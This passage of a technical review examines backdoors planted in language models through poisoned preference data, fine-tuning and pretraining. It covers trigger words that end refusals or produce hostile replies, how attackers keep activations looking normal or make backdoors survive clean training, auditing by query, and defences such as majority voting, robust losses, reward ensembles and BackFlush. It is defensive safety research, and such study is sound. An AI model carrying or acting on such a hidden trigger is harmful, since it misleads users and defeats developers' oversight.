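Two of the ToxScreen attacks are close to the politician example. In one, Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained terms for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe". The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, in up to 97% of tests. This kind of spread makes a backdoor easier to find, because an auditor who doesn't test the attacker's chosen name might still test another that works.

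The other attack trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him. With the most successful backdoors, between 55% and 100% of the replies that discussed him were negative, depending on the model. On prompts about other subjects, the rate was at most 3%. These prompts contain no unusual word, so a search through random tokens would miss the backdoor unless the auditor already suspected that Musk was the target. The judge looked for negative opinions rather than toxicity, so civil criticism also counted.

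Ordinary ability tests may help reveal a backdoor. The backdoored models' average scores stayed within about 2.5% of the clean versions' scores, but results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed by up to 10%. TruthfulQA scores fell in models trained to stop refusing and rose in models trained to be negative. Hughes and colleagues recommend watching for such shifts, but they found them by comparing the backdoored models with matching clean ones, which their auditor doesn't have.

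An attacker can also try to make a backdoored model's activations look normal. Hughes and colleagues added a penalty during training that kept the model's activations and outputs on clean prompts close to those of the original. Excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the training ruined, the models still gave negative replies in about 68% of tests with the trigger, compared with 3% without it. The same penalty largely prevented backdoors that disable refusal. Detectors that look for changed activations may therefore have more trouble with a backdoor for hostile replies than with one that disables refusal, like "SUDO".

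Hughes and colleagues describe *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which recovers poisoned examples that a model has memorised. The method assumes that every poisoned prompt starts with the same phrase, so it doesn't extend to triggers that appear elsewhere in the prompt. They also cite *AuditBench* (2026) for the finding that the right questions can reveal that some models have been altered, and a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues for the finding that how well a detector works depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. A detector that does well on strongly poisoned models may therefore miss a weaker backdoor.

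### Auditing 1,000 names

An auditor who can only query the model can test common words. For example, a developer might want to know whether any of 1,000 names of politicians, companies and countries raises the mean toxicity of replies by 0.05. The developer writes neutral prompts with a gap for the name, such as "Summarise what critics and supporters think of [name]", then puts every name into the same prompts and scores the replies with a classifier.

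For each prompt, the developer subtracts the average score across all the names from the score for one name, which cancels differences between prompts. Averaging the results over all prompts gives the effect of that name.

A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would flag about 50 of 1,000 harmless names. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests, so each name has to pass at 0.005%. The chance of even one false alarm in the whole audit is then at most 5%. The number of prompts needed for each name is

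n = ((3.89 + 1.28) × s ÷ d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the scores after pairing and d is the rise to detect. The 3.89 comes from the corrected threshold, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of finding a name that really does raise toxicity by d. If s is 0.2, which is an assumption that the developer should check with a small trial, the answer is about 430 prompts per name. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

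| Rise to detect | Standard deviation | Correction for 1,000 tests | Prompts per name | Replies in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | No | 140 | 140,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | Yes | 430 | 430,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | Yes | 1,710 | 1,710,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | Yes | 2,680 | 2,680,000 |
| 0.176 | 0.2 | Yes | 35 | 35,000 |

The last row uses the largest effect that Chen and colleagues found in LLaMA-2. A backdoor that strong would be easy to find. One that added only 0.02 would take a lot of work to find, but it would also do less damage.

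Testing in two rounds cuts the number of replies needed by more than half, to roughly 166,000, with almost the same overall chance of success. The developer first tries every name on 100 prompts and keeps those with an apparent rise above 0.02. About 160 harmless names would pass by chance, and a name with a true effect of 0.05 would pass 93% of the time. The developer then tests each name that passed on about 410 new prompts.

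A name that passes both rounds probably raises the scores, but a backdoor is only one possible reason. If the ordinary effects of names have a standard deviation of 0.03, about 48 of the 1,000 will be more than 0.05 above average even without poisoned data, and testing more prompts won't remove them. The developer can replace the name in each reply with a neutral one before scoring, which removes the name's direct effect on the classifier's score. If a clean-trained model is available, the developer can then use it to measure the net trigger effect for the names that remain.

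### Why the audit can't find a secret string

The audit tests only the names on its list, and no one would think to include an attacker's secret string. Trying every possible string becomes impossible as the strings get longer. There are about 457,000 strings of four capital letters, including "SUDO", and a well-funded developer could test them all for a strong effect. There are about 209 billion strings of eight capital letters. The competition allowed strings of up to 15 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, which gives more than 10⁶⁷ possibilities.

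A guess has to be close to the trigger before the replies change, so a searcher can't start far away and follow gradually worsening replies to it. Some near misses do work, and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" was almost as effective without its exclamation mark. But Mitka got that close by comparing embeddings, which a person who sees only replies can't do.

The audit could also miss the backdoor even if it tried the right string, because "SUDO" makes the model help with harmful requests rather than use rude language, and neutral prompts contain no harmful requests.

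## Preventing and removing the backdoor

A developer can try to prevent a backdoor by keeping poisoned data out of training, stopping the rewards from favouring abusive replies, or limiting how much the policy learns from those rewards. They can also try to remove the backdoor after training. Researchers have tested few of the available measures against poisoned feedback.

| Measure | What it is meant to stop | Evidence against poisoned feedback |
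|---|---|---|
| Cap on each contributor | Large amounts of poison from one person | OpenAI used one in 2022, but not in a test of an attack |
| Several annotators per pair | False labels | Proposed only |
| Separate prompts for the reward model and the policy | The policy meeting a secret string in training | Follows from how the attack works, not tested |
| Separate sources for demonstrations and preference pairs | One attacker poisoning both | Simulated, for a brand attack without a trigger |
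| Losses that tolerate wrong labels | Learning from false labels | Tested, with little benefit against a trigger |
| Several reward models | High rewards for toxic replies | Proposed only |
| Fewer optimisation steps | Growth of the rewarded habit | Tested by comparing lengths of training |
| Retraining on filtered data | The habit in the finished model | Tested on longer replies, with a harmful side effect |
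| Removal without knowing the trigger | The habit in the finished model | Tested on backdoors from supervised fine-tuning |

### Caps and majority votes

The policy in Rando and Tramèr's experiments learned the backdoor from about 2,127 mislabelled pairs. With a cap of 100 pairs per contributor, an attacker would need 22 accounts to supply that many. Reversing the reward model alone took 212 pairs, or three accounts. A cap therefore helps a company that knows who its annotators are, but helps much less on a website where anyone can open another account.

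When the trigger is a common word, the attacker's share of the pairs that contain it matters most. If 200 pairs mention a politician, an attacker could supply 100 of them, half the evidence about that name, without exceeding the cap. A developer could also limit each contributor's share of the pairs that contain any one word, at least for words that appear in dozens of pairs. This limit would also expose a secret string, because every pair containing it would come from the same person.

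Another option is to have three people label each pair and take the majority. Suppose one annotator in 20 is dishonest, the pool is large, the dishonest ones all want the same false label, and honest annotators never make mistakes. A false label then wins only if at least two of the three are dishonest, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

With one annotator per pair, it would be 5%. If exactly one person in a pool of 20 is dishonest, that person can win only if an honest annotator makes a mistake.

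Honest annotators make mistakes, though. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and errors were independent, each annotator would give the less common answer about 16% of the time. A lone saboteur in a group of three would then win the vote whenever at least one of the other two made a mistake, which is about 30% of the time. In a pool of 20, the saboteur would be in 15% of the groups, so about 4.4% of all pairs would get the false label they wanted, only slightly less than the 5% they could mislabel without majority voting.

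Majority voting works much better on clear cases. If honest annotators choose an insult over a polite reply only 2% of the time, the saboteur wins 4% of the votes they take part in on such pairs, or 0.6% of all pairs. Teaching a reward model to prefer abuse requires these clear cases, so voting should be more useful against a toxicity backdoor than the average rate of disagreement suggests.

This defense should also stop a single annotator from planting a secret string. Even if the annotator writes every prompt containing the string and votes on each one, between 4% and 30% of those pairs end up with false labels. The pairwise loss reverses a preference only when more than half of the labels are false.

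Having three people vote on each ranking costs three times as much as having one. Rando and Tramèr suggest a cheaper option, which is to have one person write the prompt and another rank the replies. They note that Anthropic's researchers did not explore this because a single annotator had given good results. Rando and Tramèr's simulated attack assumed that nobody checked the labels, so it doesn't show how well either precaution would work.

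### Keeping the training data separate

Training the reward model and the policy on different prompts could stop a secret-string attack, because the string would never appear in the policy's training prompts. But the reward model would still be corrupted, and if the developer later used it to train on users' prompts, the attacker could submit prompts containing "SUDO". Separate prompts do little against a common-word trigger, which ordinary users type anyway.

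Baumgärtner and colleagues instead propose using different sources for the supervised fine-tuning demonstrations and the reward model's preference pairs. Their brand attack relied on poisoning both, so an attacker who can reach only one would be at a disadvantage.

In 17 of the 18 successful attacks, the reward model scored the poisoned reply higher than the original good one in at least 82.8% of comparisons. Clean reward models did so much less often on both datasets. Poisoning only the demonstrations would therefore probably fail, while the success of an attack on the reward model alone would depend on how often the language model already mentioned the brand.

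The 82.8% figure is not a strict threshold. The attack meant to make the model criticise Coca-Cola succeeded with a reward model at 71.4%, while the one meant to make it criticise Shell failed at 91.6%. The evidence for the defence is also indirect, because Baumgärtner and colleagues only had a clean reward model rank replies from the fully poisoned system and did not train a model on its choices. Once most of the replies mentioned the brand, even the clean reward model stopped filtering out those mentions.

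DPO makes this kind of separation harder, because the labelled pairs train the language model directly.

### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Since honest annotators often disagree, researchers have designed training losses that make allowance for wrong labels. Robust DPO, one of the methods that Fu and colleagues tested, assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being wrong. It replaces the usual loss with

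corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the given label − ε × loss on the opposite label] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

If labels really are wrong at random at that rate, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on the true labels.

A targeted attack breaks this assumption. In the "SUDO" attack, most labels are false when the trigger is present, and only the usual mistakes occur when it is absent. If ε is 0.1 and a pair has a false label, the formula multiplies the loss on the false label by 1.125 and subtracts 0.125 times the loss on the true one. Both terms push the model towards the false label, so the correction makes the poison stronger. If the errors were random, correctly labelled pairs of the same kind would offset this, but the attacker has supplied almost all the pairs that contain the trigger.

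This fits Fu and colleagues' result, in which robust DPO weakened the attack only slightly.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also distinguishes targeted flips from honest noise, which it attributes to difficult judgements, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between annotators. Rando and Tramèr are more hopeful about ordinary RLHF. They suggest that it resists small attacks because it already has to work despite disagreement among annotators, but they did not test this explanation.

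Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a loss for flips that an attacker chooses. They studied log-linear models, which score a reply by a weighted sum of fixed features. In such a model, swapping a label always changes the gradient by the same amount, however far training has progressed. The size of the change is

s = β × the distance between the two replies' features

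The developer can calculate s for every pair before training without knowing which labels are false. Yang and colleagues' method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the highest s, where K is the largest number of flipped labels the developer thinks possible. If N is the original number of pairs and δ is the highest s among those left, any remaining flipped labels can shift the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K). Another version keeps the pairs with high s but gives them less weight.

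Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 pairs from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured how far each trained policy was from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the highest values of s, ordinary DPO ended at 0.155, Trim-K at 0.018 and the softer version at 0.064. The gains were much smaller when the attacker aimed for a particular policy. DPO with an extra penalty for moving away from the starting parameters ended at 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered this to 0.118.

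Trim-K would probably do little against "SUDO". The experiments had no trigger, and Trim-K scores each pair by the difference between its two replies, while the trigger is in the prompt they share. If 212 poisoned pairs were spread at random through a ranking of 42,500, removing the top 212 would catch about one poisoned pair. Trim-K could do more against an attacker who picks influential pairs, as in Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack on DPO. But Yang and colleagues also found that when the attacker flipped less than about 20% of the labels, the information lost through their defences could outweigh the benefit, and the toxicity and "SUDO" attacks needed far less than that.

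### Checking rewards with more than one model

The measures for labels don't help when an attacker supplies only prompts. For that case, Chen and colleagues propose that developers use several well-trained reward models to check the replies with high rewards, and leave out of training any reply that at least one model flags as harmful. This is the right place to intervene because the attack needs toxic replies that earn high rewards, but they did not test the idea. They expect an arms race in which attackers keep finding new mistakes for developers to fix.

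How well it works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses 10% of abusive replies. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1%. But if half of each model's misses are veiled insults that none of the three can recognise, at least 5% of abusive replies will get through, and those are the replies the attacker is looking for.

Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that such shared blind spots are common, since the prompts they found with one classifier also worked, to varying degrees, against others. Three toxicity classifiers trained on similar comments may therefore offer little more protection than one. A better combination might include a reward model trained on human preferences and a language model that judges replies by written rules. In training with automatic checks, adding even one model that detects harmful content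 could make a large difference, since the checker in Guo and colleagues' attack ignored such content altogether.

The checks also remove harmless replies. If each of three models wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and their errors are independent, the developer will discard 14% of them. Some politicians' names raise toxicity scores on their own, so the discarded replies could include many polite ones about the person the attacker has targeted, leaving fewer good examples to counteract the attack. It might be better to keep an abusive reply and give it a low reward, because reinforcement learning then discourages such replies, whereas a discarded reply has no effect on the policy.

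Using several reward models can help against false labels only if they learn from different data. Splitting 42,500 pairs at random among five models would still give each about 42 of the 212 poisoned pairs, or 0.5% of its data. If the developer assigns each annotator to one model, a lone saboteur can corrupt only one of the five, and its scores will differ from the others' when "SUDO" appears. Each model would be less accurate, however, because it would learn from a fifth of the data. According to *SAFER*, recent methods such as COBRA, fDPO and InfoRM use ensembles or simple rules to filter preference data, though they were designed for poor data in general.

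### Stopping the optimisation sooner

The comparisons of shorter and longer PPO training suggest that less optimisation gives a backdoor less time to strengthen. But Chen and colleagues warn that it may also leave a model poorly aligned.

The KL penalty formula shows how steep this trade-off can be. Suppose the starting model gives harmful answers to 30% of dangerous requests and insults 1% of users who mention a politician. The poisoned reward model scores a safe answer one point above a harmful one, but it also scores an insult about the politician one point above a polite reply. The table gives both rates under the best attainable policy.

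| Size of the penalty, β | Harmful answers to dangerous requests | Insults after the politician's name |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 14% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 60% |

The stronger penalty nearly eliminates the effect of the backdoor, but the model still gives harmful answers to one in seven dangerous requests. Changing β affects both habits in the same way, because the formula contains only the difference in reward. Stopping training early could favour the intended habit if the policy learns it faster, which is plausible when most prompts reward it and only a few contain the trigger. But the developer would have to decide when to stop without being able to see the backdoor.

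### Retraining and unlearning a known trigger

A developer who has found the poisoned data can remove it and retrain, but the retraining has to start from a model that was never trained on that data. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, that means the model from before supervised fine-tuning, because that stage also used the poisoned conversations. Reusing the old reward model would be even worse, because it would train the backdoor into the new policy.

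The filter doesn't have to catch every poisoned pair. If 2,127 of 42,500 pairs are poisoned and the filter removes 80% of them, about 425 remain, or 1%. In the "SUDO" experiments, that amount reversed the reward model's judgement, but the policy didn't learn the backdoor. The developer should still test both models again, because 1% may be enough with a different trigger or training method. Filtering can also do damage, as Wang and colleagues found when their retrained model gave more harmful replies.

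A developer who knows the trigger but not which data is poisoned can try to train the backdoor out of the model. One way is to collect the model's replies to ordinary prompts, then train it to give the same replies when the trigger is added to those prompts. If the trigger is a politician's name, the developer could instead write preference pairs that rank a polite reply about the politician above an abusive one. Both methods also need ordinary training examples, so that the model doesn't lose other abilities or start refusing to discuss the politician.

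Unlearning one word may leave related triggers in place, such as the other presidents' names that set off Hughes and colleagues' Joe Biden backdoor. With Dutta and colleagues' anger trigger, training the model to ignore a few known remarks might teach it to ignore only those. Testers should try the repaired model on names and phrases held out of the unlearning data.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

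Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, claim to have removed backdoors without knowing the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. They teach the suspect model new, harmless material and then make it unlearn that material. They report that this also removes existing backdoors, an effect they call "backdoor flushing".

In their experiments, the new material was SciQ, a set of science questions. In both phases, the model also trained on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, so that it would keep its existing abilities. For the unlearning phase, Rachapudi and colleagues tried two methods. Gradient ascent adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on the science questions, the opposite of normal training. The other method works on the model's internal representation of each science question, a long list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. It minimises

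loss = 1 − cos(current representation, −original representation)

The cosine is 1 when two arrows point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the loss falls from 2 to 0 as the representation turns to the opposite direction. Because this loss can't go above 2, the method changes the model more gently than gradient ascent, whose loss has no upper limit.

The table compares both versions with seven other removal methods. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that still produced the planted reply. The last column gives perplexity on a collection of short stories (lower is better).

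| Method | Mistral-7B, attack success | Llama-3-8B, attack success | Qwen-2.5-7B, attack success | Mistral-7B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 5.7 |
| SANDE | 47.1% | 49.0% | 57.2% | 9.2 |
| W2SDefense | 44.4% | 60.0% | 50.1% | 11.6 |
| Information Conflicts | 35.8% | 50.1% | 43.1% | 8.4 |
| BEEAR | 30.5% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 10.6 |
| Fine-Mixing | 27.8% | 27.1% | 35.1% | 16.1 |
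| Model-Merging | 20.2% | 25.1% | 27.2% | 15.1 |
| Locphylax | 13.3% | 27.1% | 22.9% | 10.6 |
| BackFlush, gradient ascent | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 10.5 |
| BackFlush, rotation | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 6.4 |

Several of the other methods need a clean model. Fine-Mixing and Model-Merging combine its parameters with those of the suspect model, and W2SDefense trains the suspect model to imitate it. SANDE and BEEAR need a good guess about the planted behaviour. Locphylax is the closest to BackFlush, since it plants artificial triggers and then unlearns them, which is meant to remove the original backdoor too.

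The rotation version of BackFlush also kept accuracy on clean questions close to its previous level, between 1.1 points lower and 1.6 points higher. It brought attack success below 1% for four kinds of trigger (typing errors, repeated words, phrases and patterns).

These results are impressive, but Rachapudi and colleagues planted all the backdoors through supervised fine-tuning. They describe how an attacker could corrupt a reward model, but did not test BackFlush on a model trained that way. Their examples of planted replies are mostly short, fixed statements, including ethnic slurs and false news about Elon Musk. A policy trained on a corrupted reward model may instead learn to be hostile in many ways, and the experiments don't show whether flushing would remove that tendency.

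It is also unclear how much flushing contributed. The TriviaQA questions were the clean part of the data used to train the poisoned models, and the model kept training on them throughout the removal. The comparison doesn't include a model given only this extra clean training. If clean training alone lowered the success rate from 94% to 20%, most of the improvement would not be due to flushing.

It is also puzzling that the rotation version preserved each model's watermark, a secret prompt with a fixed reply that lets the owner prove where the model came from. Rachapudi and colleagues say that a watermark works in the same way as a backdoor. If the method can erase a backdoor but spare a watermark without knowing either trigger, an attacker might be able to make a backdoor survive by planting it the way the owner planted the watermark.

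BackFlush also includes a detector, based on the finding that a model with a backdoor learns another one more easily. The tester trains the suspect model and a clean one on an artificial trigger and compares their losses in the first few steps. The detector therefore needs a clean model, although the removal method does not. The paper describes tests on 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen, but its results table lists an 8-billion version of Llama and a 7-billion version of Qwen. Anyone testing the method independently would first have to establish which models were used.

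### Can a backdoor survive later clean training?

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the model further on clean data, and most models go through several more rounds of training anyway. But if the trigger is a secret string, clean data contains nothing that directly corrects the model's response to it, so the backdoor disappears only if other changes from the training happen to disrupt it.

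*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) provides the best-known early evidence that backdoors deliberately fine-tuned into language models can survive clean safety training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through a longer training process. They trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then put the models through supervised fine-tuning, DPO on Anthropic's preference data and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all with clean data. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The trigger was either a rare string of symbols or any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's computers.

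The table shows how often the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data therefore removed almost none of the backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning even brought it out, because the model had to learn the chat format before it could act on what it had read. The rates look high because they count the best of 32 attempts. If all prompts were equally likely to set off the backdoor, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% to about 0.3%. Even the lower rate may be enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but a user who asks a single question about a politician would rarely see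 the effect.

The backdoor persisted more in larger models. With the file path as the trigger, the final rate was 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 92.7% for the largest. These are all small models, so the trend may not continue at the size of commercial ones.

The format of the training data made an even bigger difference. The results above come from documents that stated the rule in prose, such as a note about a software update. When Hu and colleagues instead used sample conversations that showed the behaviour, the final rate for the largest model was only 3.2% with the file path and zero with the rare string. They suggest that the prose gave the model a general belief it could apply in new situations, while the conversations taught it a pattern that later training overwrote.

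A backdoor learnt from feedback would probably be less persistent. The command in these experiments was a fixed string, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether more varied behaviour would last as well. Their clean training, on polite conversation or ordinary command-line tasks, also didn't teach the model that the command was wrong. Safety training, by contrast, directly discourages abusive replies, and when the trigger is a politician's name, some of that training will involve conversations about that politician.

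Other evidence suggests that the backdoor could be hard to remove. Guo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning spread a backdoor to new kinds of harm better than supervised fine-tuning did. If general lessons last longer than specific ones, as Hu and colleagues suggest, a backdoor from reinforcement learning could persist. A secret string would also be absent from clean preference data, just as the rare string was absent from Hu and colleagues' later training. And poisoned feedback enters late in training, so fewer clean stages follow it.

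Researchers could test this because Rando and Tramèr have released their poisoned reward models and language models. They could train the "SUDO" language models further on clean preference data, with a clean reward model, and measure the trigger's effect after each round. To run the same test with a politician's name as the trigger, they would first need a model in which the name reliably produces toxic replies. They would also need a comparison model trained without the poisoned data and given the same extra training.
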